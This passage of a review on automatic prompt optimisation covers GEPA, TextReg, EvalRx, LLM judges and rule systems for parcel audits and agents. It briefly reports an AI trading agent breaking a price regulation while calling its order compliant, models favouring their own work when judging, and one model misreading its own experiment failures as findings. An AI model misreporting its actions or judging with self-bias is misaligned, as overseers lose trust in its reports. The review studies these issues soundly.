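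GEPA's developers had reported a gain of 20 points on HotpotQA, but with a weaker model that had to search for the articles itself. Giummarra and colleagues used a stronger model and gave it ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, so a better prompt had much less to correct.

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 held up on new problems for both models. Giummarra and colleagues inspected every DeepSeek answer that had changed. The new prompt fixed 18 answers and broke 4. In 12 of the 18, the model had reached its output limit without giving a final answer. In the other six, it had already found the right value but written it in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as "106" instead of "106°". They found no case where the new prompt corrected visibly faulty mathematics. Users benefit from getting a finished answer, but a change such as adding a degree sign may matter only to the scoring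 program.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) found no average gain from rewritten prompts. GPT-4o-mini was both the proposing model and the target on six benchmarks, with 200 test cases each. The rewritten prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many cases the search could use, while the plain prompt scored 74.5%. Putting 200 of the search cases in the prompt as worked examples instead raised the average to 77.8%, and picking the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300 raised it to 78.3%.

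This is evidence against one limited version of the method. The search ran for at most three rounds, and Krazius and colleagues built their own version of a published optimiser because its code was not available. GPT-4o-mini, which proposed the prompts, is also much weaker than GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote them in the other experiments. Still, a team that has a few hundred marked cases should probably try using them as examples before running a search.

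Rewriting seems to help most when the task has a requirement that the original prompt leaves out and the feedback reveals. On PUPA, the requirement was to remove private details; on MATH-500, to finish with an answer in the expected form; and for the research agent, to check that a page supports the claim. Rewriting did little for exam questions and for HotpotQA with the paragraphs supplied, where the question already contains nearly everything a capable model needs. Poor starting prompts can't fully explain the gains, because the research agent's original prompts were more than 1,000 words long. The pattern suggests that rewriting could help in the clinic's case, where the fault was a missing requirement.

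### Harder versions of the same task

A prompt can do well on new cases of the same kind and still fail when the cases become harder or take a different form. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study this problem under the name *prompt distributional overfitting*. They define it with the gap between a prompt's error on a different set of tasks, *D*′, and its error on the cases used to write it:

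gap = error on *D*′ − error on the training cases

Distributional overfitting occurs when a search lowers the training error but widens this gap. Fu and colleagues blame long prompts full of narrow rules. In a counting task, for example, "list each item before giving the total" is useful for every question, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" is useful for very few. They express the cost of such rules as:

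inefficiency = length of the prompt × (1 − average scope of its instructions)

Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Scope is how relevant an instruction is to inputs in general, from 0 to 1. A 1,000-token prompt scores 200 if its instructions have an average scope of 0.8, and 800 if their average scope is 0.2.

Nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg never calculates this number. It tries to keep the number low in three steps:

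1. A model sorts each suggested correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also keeps a record of rules that have come up before, since a recurring rule is more likely to be general.
2. After each rewrite, a model compares the new prompt with the old one. If the prompt has grown too much or become narrower, the model writes advice on how to shorten or generalise it.
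3. The next rewrite makes the necessary corrections and follows this advice where it can.

Fu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write prompts for logic puzzles with three objects, puzzles about tracking three shuffled objects, and school mathematics problems. They then tested the prompts on puzzles with five and seven objects and on two other sets of arithmetic problems. The comparison included TextGrad, an earlier method that also rewrites prompts using written criticism, and a fixed prompt asking the model to think step by step. The figures below are average accuracies over four small models.

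| Test | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
| Logic puzzles, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled objects, five | 56.5 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Shuffled objects, seven | 52.0 | 57.7 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 87.4 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.7 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test, while TextReg's did worse in only two. TextReg's advantage over the fixed prompt was about 12 points on shuffled objects, about 2 on logic puzzles and roughly zero on arithmetic.

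The experiment measures overfitting less directly than the definition describes. A fifth small model was the target during the search, so every test changed the model as well as the task. The main comparison also reports accuracy on the harder tests instead of the gap, so a method could score highest by writing better prompts in general, without reducing overfitting.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar remedy in a system called GRACE. GRACE rejects any rewrite that does not improve the validation score. After five rejections in a row, the proposing model condenses the prompt, merging repeated points and replacing case-specific instructions with more general ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the target, GRACE averaged 94.1% on five hard reasoning tasks, compared with 89.4% for the best rival method and 77.5% for the original prompt.

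Those scores are probably too high for all the optimisation methods, because Shi and colleagues tested several prompts that had done well on validation and reported the best test result. The results support the idea that condensing a prompt helps a search that has stopped making progress. However, the tests used new cases of the same tasks, so they do not show that the shorter prompt works better on harder tasks.

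### Moving a prompt to another model

A developer who switches to a cheaper model, or runs several models at once, needs to know whether a fix for one model will work on another. In the original GEPA experiments, prompts written with a small Qwen model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points, but later results are more mixed.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They used 1,118 chess puzzles, half for the search and half for testing. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the proposing model in methods that needed one, and eight other models were the targets. Every search started with an instruction to find the single best move.

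The six optimisation methods had uneven results even before any transfer. The search changed the prompt at least once in 43 combinations of method and target. Average accuracy was lower than with the original prompt in 16 of these and significantly higher in 14. The largest average gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. No method improved the average for GPT-5.6 Luna, and one cut its accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

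Lesort and colleagues then took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it, unchanged, to the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt written for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models. Jev is an unusual source because it picks a move from the list of legal ones instead of writing text. The gains from its prompt ranged from 0.18 points (one puzzle) to 3.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best method run directly on DeepSeek V4 Pro had averaged 16.3%.

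The prompt for Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. A large gain on one model is therefore a poor predictor of how the same prompt will do on other models.

These figures somewhat overstate the prompts' benefit, because Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the test puzzles and then measured transfer on the same puzzles. This inflates the gain on the original model most, but it could also favour prompts that suit those positions. The bias is less likely to explain the losses, because it would tend to hide them.

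A study of group chats shows that a fix can work on a new subject and still fail on another model. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) worked on separating parallel conversations in a busy chat channel. They adapted GEPA to edit either the instructions or the way the prompt lays out the chat log, for example by adding a list of participants to each conversation. They searched for fixes for Qwen3.5-9B using chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

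The best new layout averaged 68.7 across seven measures on new Ubuntu chats, while the best hand-refined prompt averaged 57.5. Without further changes, the same layout also beat the hand-refined prompts on chats about other topics and on chats from Slack, a different platform from the one used in the search.

The researchers then tested the prompts on Gemma-4-12B. The new layouts had helped Qwen with all four methods they tried for assigning messages to conversations, but on Gemma they did worse than the original layout with most of the four. The rewritten instructions had been less reliable on Qwen, but on Gemma they beat the original instructions in every case where the search had changed them. A rule in plain words may carry over more easily than a layout adjusted to one model. Takada and colleagues ran each search only once and tried only one other model, so this is only a reasonable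 guess.

Shi and colleagues also tested their prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on other models, and report that GRACE's prompts transferred better than those of rival methods. This is a reason to prefer GRACE's prompts when a developer has to reuse one. Reuse is still risky, since the chess results include many losses as well as gains, so it is sensible to treat a prompt from another model as one more proposal and test it against the new model's current prompt. A later section covers whether old fixes are still useful after a model upgrade.

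### Defects that no answer key contains

Benchmark experiments can measure churn and transfer because the correct answers or scoring rules are set in advance. The proposing model often benefits from this too. In Mitra and Mahmud's system, GPT-5 received the correct answer alongside each wrong one wherever the task had one. A dermatologist might note only that a reply is unsafe, and might be mistaken. The benchmark gains therefore show how well models can rewrite prompts when the feedback is mostly reliable, and may overstate how well they do with ordinary reviewers' comments.

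Checking replies against an answer key also misses faults that nobody thought to include. A program that checked only whether the clinic's chatbot had named an effective acne treatment would have passed the reply about isotretinoin, even though the chatbot had failed to ask a question it should have asked. Once an expert has noticed such a fault, a developer can write a test for it, but a benchmark written beforehand can't be used to estimate how many similar faults remain.

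The scoring rule sometimes penalises an answer that a knowledgeable reader would prefer. SkillOpt's harmful edit for DeepSeek on HotpotQA instructed the model to include qualifying phrases, so it might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The score fell because the expected answer was shorter, but someone looking up a town's population might well prefer the version with the date. That would give an expert choosing between two prompts a reason to pick the one with the lower score.

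A model can also improve on a benchmark without getting better at the activity that the benchmark is supposed to represent. Lesort and colleagues could check this in chess, because a chess program can easily and almost perfectly evaluate any move in any position. They had the three strongest models with significant gains on the puzzles play up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from ten starting positions. On average, the quality of the models' moves did not improve significantly. Such a check is rarely this easy, and in the clinic it would require an expert to read complete conversations with real patients.

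The finding that edits can do harm applies more readily to expert work than the size of the gains does. Mitra and Mahmud could count the answers that their edits broke only because they scored the same test cases with both prompts. An edit to a medical chatbot could do similar damage, and experts who review only the conversations they originally marked would see the improved replies but miss the ones that got worse elsewhere.

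## An experiment that tests the diagnosis before the repair

The benchmark experiments mostly measured whether a fix worked, and less often whether the explanation behind it was right. That explanation can be badly wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave its employees' tasks to leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A proposing model that made the same mistake might add a page of advice to a prompt when the developer only needed to raise the limit.

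*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests an explanation before designing a repair around it. An AI agent runs the whole process on a separate target model, starting with cases that have known answers. Before any analysis, the system splits these cases into an exploration set, which the agent can study freely, and a confirmation set, which is held back until the final test.

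### From a failure to a tested explanation

The process has five stages:

1. **Probe.** The agent runs the target model and takes many measurements of each case, including the successes. It might check whether the answer changes when the question is reworded, or whether the reply breaks the required format. With an open model, it can also measure internal activity, such as how attention is spread over the input. If no existing tool measures what the agent suspects, it can write a program that does.
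2. **Explore.** Statistical tests pick out the measurements that go together with wrong answers. Testing 44 irrelevant measurements at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms, so EvalRx applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings.
3. **Diagnose.** The agent turns the findings into one to three hypotheses and writes down how to test each one.
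4. **Verify.** EvalRx runs the tests as written. A hypothesis is *supported* if the effect goes in the predicted direction, is large enough and survives the correction. It is *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it, and *inconclusive* otherwise.
5. **Repair.** The agent uses the supported hypotheses to design repairs, picks the best one on the exploration cases, and compares it with the unchanged model on the sealed cases.

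Each hypothesis has five parts, which the agent cannot change once testing starts. The clinic could have written one about its chatbot, which recommended isotretinoin without asking about pregnancy:

| Part | What it specifies | The clinic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A concrete cause | The model knows the risk but doesn't raise it unless the patient brings up pregnancy |
| Affected cases | A rule that a program can use to select them | Conversations in which a patient asks for a drug on a list of those that harm a fetus |
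| Expected direction | What should change, and which way | The chatbot warns the patient more often if she mentions that she may want children soon |
| Test | The measurement, the statistical test and the smallest effect that counts | Run each conversation with and without that remark, and look for at least 30 points more warnings in a paired test |
| Required evidence | Whether a natural association is enough or the test needs a deliberate change | A deliberate change, here the added remark |

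If the chatbot recommended the capsules just as readily to patients who made the remark, the clinic would have to look for another cause.

In the reported experiments, the agent tested its hypotheses on the same exploration cases that had suggested them. EvalRx can use a separate set for this, but Liu and colleagues left it out. In pilot runs, the separate set had too few failures of each kind to confirm many explanations. Writing the test down first stops the agent from adjusting its prediction afterwards, but a pattern that arose by chance in those cases will still be there when the agent tests it. Tests that deliberately change the input are less exposed to this problem because they produce new outputs.

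### The four conditions for accepting a repair

EvalRx sorts repairs into four levels, and the agent starts with the lowest level that could address the cause. Level 1 changes the input, for example by rewriting the prompt. Level 2 changes the scaffold, perhaps by adding a second call to the model or an outside tool. Level 3 changes the model's internal calculations while it runs, but not its stored weights. Level 4 retrains the model and always needs a person's approval.

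In slightly simplified notation, the rule for accepting a repair is:

*A* = 1[*h* supported] × 1[gain > *δ*] × 1[harm ≤ *ρ*] × 1[level ≤ *L*]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A single failure therefore makes *A* zero, and the current version stays in place. In words, the conditions are:

- The hypothesis *h* behind the repair passed its test.
- On the sealed cases, the repair improves the faulty behaviour by more than a minimum, *δ*, set in advance.
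- The harm to other behaviour stays within a set limit, *ρ*.
- The repair goes no deeper than the approved level, *L*.

EvalRx measures harm against both the current version and the original model, to catch losses that build up over several repairs. Suppose the limit is 2 points and each repair lowers scores elsewhere by 1.5 points. The second repair would pass a comparison with the current version, but it would leave the model 3 points below the original, so EvalRx would reject it.

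### Two proposing agents on the same targets

Most of the experiments in the previous section used a single proposing model. Comparing studies can't show which proposer is better, because their targets and tasks also differ. Liu and colleagues ran their text experiments twice on the same targets, each time with a different agent.

The targets were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families. Each model attempted four tasks: sorting words, judging what caused an event, school mathematics and HotpotQA. This made 16 combinations of model and task.

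| Proposing agent | Combinations improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 14 of 16 | 4.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Antigravity | 12 of 16 | 5.1 points |

The Claude agent also improved 10 of 12 combinations on tasks with images and 6 of 8 on tasks with sound.

The text results show that the procedure can work with proposing models from two companies, but they don't show which model is better. The averages differ by 0.4 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 1 point if each combination had 125 test cases and the two agents' repairs gave different results on a fifth of them.

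Results for a single combination can vary much more. With the Gemini agent, the smallest Gemma model gained 16.2 points on word sorting. In a separate comparison of Gemma models, where the agent isn't named, the same model gained 3.2 points on the same task.

Both averages probably overestimate the value of the agents' proposals a little. When a repair fails the final test, the old version stays and the combination shows no change, so the averages include the gains from accepted repairs but not the losses that rejected ones would have caused.

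The two agents also differed in more than the model that wrote the repairs. Claude Code and Antigravity are different programs, and each did its own probing and diagnosis. One agent might find better explanations while the other writes better prompts, and the averages would not show it. A cleaner comparison would give several models the same failures, diagnosis and budget, and repeat each run several times.

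Even then, the ranking might depend on the task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined the edits that prompt optimisers make and found that failures were associated with particular combinations of edit type and benchmark. A proposing model that tends to add long procedures could do best on one task and worst on another.

Liu and colleagues found the Claude agent's text hard to read, so they took their detailed examples from the Gemini agent. Readability would matter to a clinic whose dermatologist has to check the diagnosis.

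### A repair that worked without a confirmed explanation

The detailed examples cover three repairs. The number of cases in the last column follows from the published percentages and counts.

| Task | Target model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fixed | Broken | Right before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | Gemma-4-E2B | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 | 63 of 128 |
| Sorting words | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 | 15 of 125 |
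| Answering questions about audio | Gemma-4-E2B | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 | 55 of 128 |

All three gains easily pass the paired sign test described earlier.

For the charts, the agent took 26 measurements and selected nine for closer screening, and one of those survived the correction. It formed two hypotheses, one about calculation errors and one about consistency across datasets, and both passed their tests. The repair was a level 2 scaffold called "transcribe then refine zoom".

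In the word-sorting task, seven of 44 measurements survived. The strongest finding was that the model's results changed when the agent reworded the task without changing its meaning. All three hypotheses passed, including one that the model got stuck repeating itself. The agent then added a level 1 instruction to copy the words strictly. Accuracy more than doubled, but the model now got five of the 15 previously correct answers wrong.

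In the audio case, by contrast, none of the agent's hypotheses passed. Two were inconclusive, and the tests refuted a third, that the model's prior expectations about language caused its errors. The agent still used the two inconclusive hypotheses to design a scaffold called "verify then commit", and accuracy on the sealed cases rose by 17 points.

A repair can therefore work even when the reason given for it has no support. The acceptance rule would reject the audio repair because no hypothesis passed. Liu and colleagues report it separately as an "empirical repair" and keep a record of the failed explanations. But the totals for improved combinations don't show how many of the repairs had a confirmed explanation.

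A developer who only needs better answers to similar questions could reasonably use the audio repair, since the gain appeared on unseen cases. The lack of an explanation matters when something changes, such as the model. If the word-sorting instruction works by preventing copying errors, it will probably do little for a model that already copies accurately. Nobody can make a similar prediction about the audio repair. "Verify then commit" is also general enough to help with many faults, which fits the earlier guess by Melcer and colleagues that rewritten prompts often help in general ways.

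Even when evidence supports an explanation, the repair may work for a different reason. Calculation errors were among the hypothesised causes of the chart mistakes, but transcribing a chart and zooming in might just as well correct misread numbers. Checking whether the 45 fixed answers had contained calculation errors would be one way to find out.

EvalRx also hasn't been compared with an agent that proposes repairs without a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues propose this comparison, with equal budgets, as future work. The gains show that the whole process can produce useful repairs, but without this comparison we can't tell whether testing the diagnosis makes them better.

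They acknowledge several other limits. The agent chose its repairs using the exploration cases, which may favour repairs tailored to those examples. The sealed cases give a fair test of the repair it chose, but the agent may have rejected a better one earlier. Each combination of model and task received at most one accepted repair, so the experiments don't show whether repeated repairs add up or undo each other. The target models may also have seen some of the public benchmarks in training.

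### Asking a model to judge rival proposals

EvalRx compares repairs by running them on cases with known answers. A developer who doesn't have those answers might ask a model to read the proposed repairs and choose one. A study of flawed research plans suggests how reliable that choice would be.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) started from descriptions of experiments in published machine-learning papers. A model inserted one methodological flaw into a copy of each description, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The edit typically changed 2% of the text. The models under test then read both versions and chose the sounder design. They judged each of the 1,858 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time.

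Random guessing would get both orders right 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 got both right 77.9% of the time. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 43% of the time, although about 66% of its individual choices were correct. Opus 4.6 changed its verdict with the order in 871 pairs, nearly half of them. When models were right in only one order, the original design usually came first in that order. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

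Asking twice is still useful. The published figures imply that when Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right about 81% of the time. A developer could use the consistent verdicts to narrow a list of proposals and send the rest to an expert or a larger test.

Models often noticed the flaw and still chose the wrong design. Ebadian and colleagues found that when a model was right in only one order, its reasoning for the correct choice had accurately identified the planted flaw in 85.5% of cases. When models chose the flawed version, they sometimes excused the flaw as standard practice or praised the text for describing the faulty step openly. Some took extra detail as a sign of rigour, which could also lead a judge to prefer a long, specific prompt to a short one that works better.

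In one variation, the judging model also received three written critiques of each design, with the problems sorted by severity. This raised accuracy on 896 difficult pairs, by more for Claude Opus 4.7 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the gain may be luck, because at least one of three strong models, including these two, had already got each pair wrong. Some would probably come out right on a second attempt even without the critiques.

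Telling the model that one design contained a flaw also helped, and naming the type of flaw helped further. A developer comparing real proposals won't know the flaw in advance, but an expert can say what to look for. The clinic's dermatologist, for example, could ask the judge to check whether each instruction would still work if the patient never named the drug.

Rating each design separately removes the effect of order, but every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate this way than in its individual side-by-side choices. Opus 5 scored the original higher than the flawed copy in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

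These figures are only a rough guide to how well models would judge prompt fixes. Human reviewers' checks suggest about 86% of the pairs were valid, so some apparent errors may be defensible choices. Ebadian and colleagues also removed many easy pairs, which lowers the scores. But real proposals usually differ in several ways at once, which makes them harder to compare than two texts with a single planted flaw. A prompt fix also takes much less work to test than a research plan, so a model's opinion of it matters less.

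### Models that prefer their own work

A judge may also favour a proposal it wrote itself. At the clinic, a model comparing its own instruction with one written by the dermatologist could choose its own even when it is the worse of the two.

More capable models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and sometimes increased it.

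The effect can also be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. The judge's character affected the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family.

Garg tested for the bias in judging stories, so its size in judging proposed fixes for another model is uncertain. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a model family that wrote none of the proposals. Removing the names may not be enough, because a model could still favour its own style of writing. EvalRx largely avoids the problem at the final step, because a repair has to produce more correct answers on the sealed cases, regardless of how the agent rates its wording.

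## Deployed systems that learn from reviewers' corrections

A benchmark comes with correct answers, but a company has to get them from its staff. In some jobs, staff already check every case, so their corrections can both reveal a system's faults and test the fixes. Several companies have published accounts of systems that learn from such corrections or from logs of the companies' own agents. The accounts differ in how much of the repair a model did.

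### Turning auditors' work into rules

*Trace2Policy* (2026), by Zha, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese logistics company SF Express, describes a system for auditing appeals about damaged parcels. For each appeal, an auditor consults several internal systems, approves or rejects the appeal, and assigns it to a category.

The team first recorded two expert auditors' work, including which windows they opened, what they clicked and what they typed. A model that can read screenshots turned 555 recordings into 476 usable records of what the auditor looked at, what they decided and why. Another model then condensed the records into a rule document.

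This first version was no help. On 111 cases, five models averaged 69.2% accuracy with the rules and 70.3% without them. The team then improved the document over eight rounds. In each round they ran the rules on 10 to 20 new cases, compared the results with the auditors' decisions, and sorted every error into one of three types:

- *Missing*: no rule covers the case.
- *Wrong*: a rule covers the case but prescribes the wrong decision.
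- *Conflict*: two or more rules apply and contradict each other.

In these eight rounds, people did the diagnosis, the patching and the checking. They grouped the errors by cause before changing anything. In round five, for example, six errors had two causes, and two patches corrected four of the six. Using fewer patches reduces the chance of breaking something else. The procedure also includes a regression check, which accepts a patch only if it doesn't break cases that the old rules got right.

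### Three hidden conventions

The most useful discoveries were three conventions that experienced auditors followed without thinking and that no manual described.

The first convention concerned the codes for who is liable for the damage. The audit screen shows the current code, which a reviewer may have changed minutes earlier, not the original. In round three the team had added a rule to reject appeals that showed a "shared liability" code. Two rounds later, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, and the team found the cause by examining the errors. Under the new rule, the model goes by the words the reviewer used to describe their action. The second convention was that a "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment meant the reviewer was reassigning liability and had therefore accepted the appeal. The third was that headquarters sometimes took some action on a case without granting what the appellant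 had asked for, which the old rules had wrongly counted as approval.

In batches this small, a single case moves the score by 5 to 10 points, so changes in accuracy between rounds are not very informative. The conventions are better evidence that studying errors was worthwhile, because anyone who knows the audit system can check whether they are true.

With the refined rules, the five models averaged 78.9% on the 111 cases, but the team had used those cases to refine the rules. On 40 other cases, the models averaged 75.1% with the refined rules and 76.4% with the first version. The refined rules did raise the models' accuracy in choosing the right category, from 36.4% to 52.2%. The refinement therefore seems to have helped the models classify appeals as auditors do, but not decide them more accurately.

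### Comparison with approving everything

In production, the company used a 1,193-line Python program, based on the rules, that makes decisions without calling a model. A person wrote the rules and revised them daily over 22 days. Auditors approve about three-quarters of appeals, so the program has to do better than a system that approves everything.

| Method | Cases used to develop the rules (993) | Held-out cases (1,462) | A recent week (894) |
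|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every appeal | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without rules | 43.8% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the refined rules as a prompt | 69.8% | | |
| The model-only system used before | 72.7% | | |
| Rules compiled to code | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Compiled rules, with a model for unresolved cases | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% |

The program scored 79.6%, five points better than approving everything, but this was on the cases that guided its development. On the held-out cases its lead was 0.7 points, or about ten appeals out of 1,462, which could easily be chance. The recent week is not an independent test either, because the team wrote some of the rules in response to it.

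Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because a system that approves everything never catches an appeal that should fail. According to a comment in the program's code, the company would rather reject too many appeals than approve too many, since staff can reconsider a rejection but can't undo an approval. On the held-out cases, the program caught 29% of the appeals that auditors rejected, and about half of its rejections were right. This result is modest but may still be useful.

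The true figures may be lower still, because auditors saw the system's answer before deciding and may sometimes have agreed with it when they would otherwise have decided differently. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to measure accuracy. (PROCTOR, the system in the next section, had a more serious problem with its labels.) The three sets add up to the 3,349 cases reported for the 22-day deployment, but the largest set dates from just before the deployment began.

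### The harm from a model as a safety net

Many developers combine fixed rules with a model that handles whatever the rules can't resolve. The program contained such a fallback but never used it, because an earlier rule approved all unresolved appeals. When the team switched the fallback on, Claude Opus 4.6 received between 13% and 20% of the cases. Accuracy fell on all three sets, and on the last two it was lower than if every appeal had been approved. The model rejected too many of the appeals it received, which auditors usually approved.

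The team nearly missed this because a network setting made every call to the model fail in their first run. The program approved the appeal whenever a call failed, so the fallback seemed harmless. They noticed the problem only because the logs showed many cases going to the model and no successful replies.

### A held-out set where the compiled rules lost

A separate set of 139 held-out cases gave a very different ranking.

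| Method | Correct decisions | Rejections caught | Correct categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every appeal | 77.0% | 0% | |
| Rules compiled to code | 74.1% | 28% | |
| Opus without rules | 82.7% | 56% | 36.7% |
| Opus with the first rules | 74.1% | 63% | 36.7% |
| Opus with rules refined by people | 77.2% | 90% | 48.0% |
| Opus with rules refined by a model | 80.6% | 79% | 50.4% |

The compiled rules did worse than approving everything and 8.6 points worse than Opus with no rules. They missed 23 of the 32 appeals that should have failed. At least one version of the written rules caught 22 of those 23, usually on the principle that an appeal fails if an earlier audit has settled the point and the appellant offers no new evidence. This principle was in the rule document, but nobody had put it into the code because it made too little difference on the production cases to meet the team's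 threshold.

Opus without rules scored 43.8% on the production cases and 82.7% on this set. The share of approvals was nearly the same in both sets, so the mix of decisions can't explain such a large difference. The model probably received different instructions or information in the two tests, so it is hard to say how well a model does this job without rules.

The table also shows that a rule document can make a capable model worse. With the first rules, Opus's score fell by 8.6 points, while the score of a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, rose from 50.4% to 73.2%. Zha and colleagues think strong models follow explicit rules even when their own reasoning is better. The refined rules made Opus much better at catching bad appeals and choosing categories, but it also rejected more good appeals.

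### Replacing the experts' hours with a model

The eight rounds of refinement took about 70 hours of expert time. In an automated version, Opus applies the rules to 15 cases per round, and Kimi K2.5 diagnoses the errors and writes the patches. Eight rounds take two to three hours and cost $5 to $10, excluding the cost of the auditors' decisions, which the automated version still needs as correct answers.

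On the 139 cases, the model's rules did about as well as the experts' rules. On the smaller set of 40, the two did equally well on decisions, but the experts' rules were clearly better on categories, scoring 52.2% against 38.8%. Three automated runs with Opus scored from 75.5% to 84.2% on the 139 cases, so a company that runs the process once can't be sure of getting a good set of rules.

The automated version has an acceptance gate that reruns the previous round's 15 cases and discards the new patches if accuracy drops by more than 2%. A net loss of one correct answer in 15 lowers accuracy by nearly 7 points, so the gate rejects any net loss, even one caused by random variation. In a comparison, the gate made no difference to the decisions and lowered accuracy on categories by about 5 points. The team switched it off in the configuration they call "deployed", although the paper elsewhere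 describes the check during refinement as always on.

People can also write bad fixes. One practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without testing it first. Average accuracy on the 111 cases fell to 66.8%, lower than the models scored with no rules.

The method also seemed to work on a legal task, but the test questions were not truly held out. People refined a set of rules over two rounds, using hearsay questions like those in Mitra and Mahmud's experiment. They set aside 30 questions for finding errors and 64 for testing. Average accuracy on the 64 rose from 83.9% to 92.2%, but an appendix confirms that the first round also drew on Opus's errors on those questions. A similar leak greatly inflated the score in Mitra and Mahmud's experiment. The leak here affects only the legal test, not the results for parcels. The automated version, tested separately, lowered accuracy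 by 2.2 points on hearsay and raised it by an average of one point across four public tasks.

### Rules as code and rules as prompts

The code reached 79.6% and the prompt 69.8%, but the program also differs from the rule document in content. It contains extra rules from 22 days of daily work, approves by default, and leaves out at least one of the document's principles. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of writing the rules as code from that of the additional engineering.

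Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a cleaner test in *NOMOS*. They gave a customer-service agent a written policy in its prompt, and in one condition a program also checked each action before it took effect. With the check, the share of record-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline task and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail task. The agent completed at least as many tasks as it did without the check. The original airline figure would be 36.8% under a looser reading of a rule about customers confirming changes, but the improvement is large under either reading.

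A model extracted the program's rules from the policy text, and many of its first attempts were unusable. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. A person or a model would infer the exception, but a program applies the rule literally. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for faults of this kind.

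Stronger models also break rules in their prompts. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models traded shares in a simulated market under written regulations. GPT-6 Astra broke a regulation in 8.0% of the orders it submitted and Claude Fable in 11.5%, and a program rejected those orders. In one older run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a price had risen by more than the permitted 10%, placed a sale at that price anyway, and described the order as compliant. Some violations were harder to avoid because the prompt left out details that the program used in its checks.

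A rule that a program can test exactly, such as a price limit, is therefore safer written as code. Code is less suitable for rules about what a model says. The clinic could have a program block isotretinoin appointments until the patient's record contains an answer about pregnancy, but the program would also have to recognise a request for "strong acne capsules" as a request for isotretinoin. A later section discusses this choice for coding agents.

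### How much of a rule comes from the reviewer

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleene, the code review system of the Japanese company GA technologies, which mostly relies on a model to turn reviewers' corrections into rules. Kleene first tests whether a reviewer's comment is needed by hiding it and having a model review the same code up to three times. It is designed to keep the comment only if the model never raises the same issue. In 974 tests, the model found the issue about 36% of the time. Kleene then writes rules from the remaining comments.

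These rules contain much more than the reviewers wrote. The researchers examined 12 rules and found 56 clauses that Kleene later cited as reasons for its comments. Only two were explicit in the original discussion. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16. In one case, a reviewer had only asked for a minimum and maximum number of items in a list. The model added an explanation about the resources needed to process each item, and two months later Kleene used that explanation to criticise a different piece of code.

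The additions may be useful. In a small test with ten faulty pieces of code, a model found three of the faults without help, eight with the reviewer's original comments, and all ten with the extracted rules. But a rule that began with an expert's comment may contain things the expert hasn't endorsed. At the clinic, the dermatologist would need to read the finished instruction as well as write the note that prompted it.

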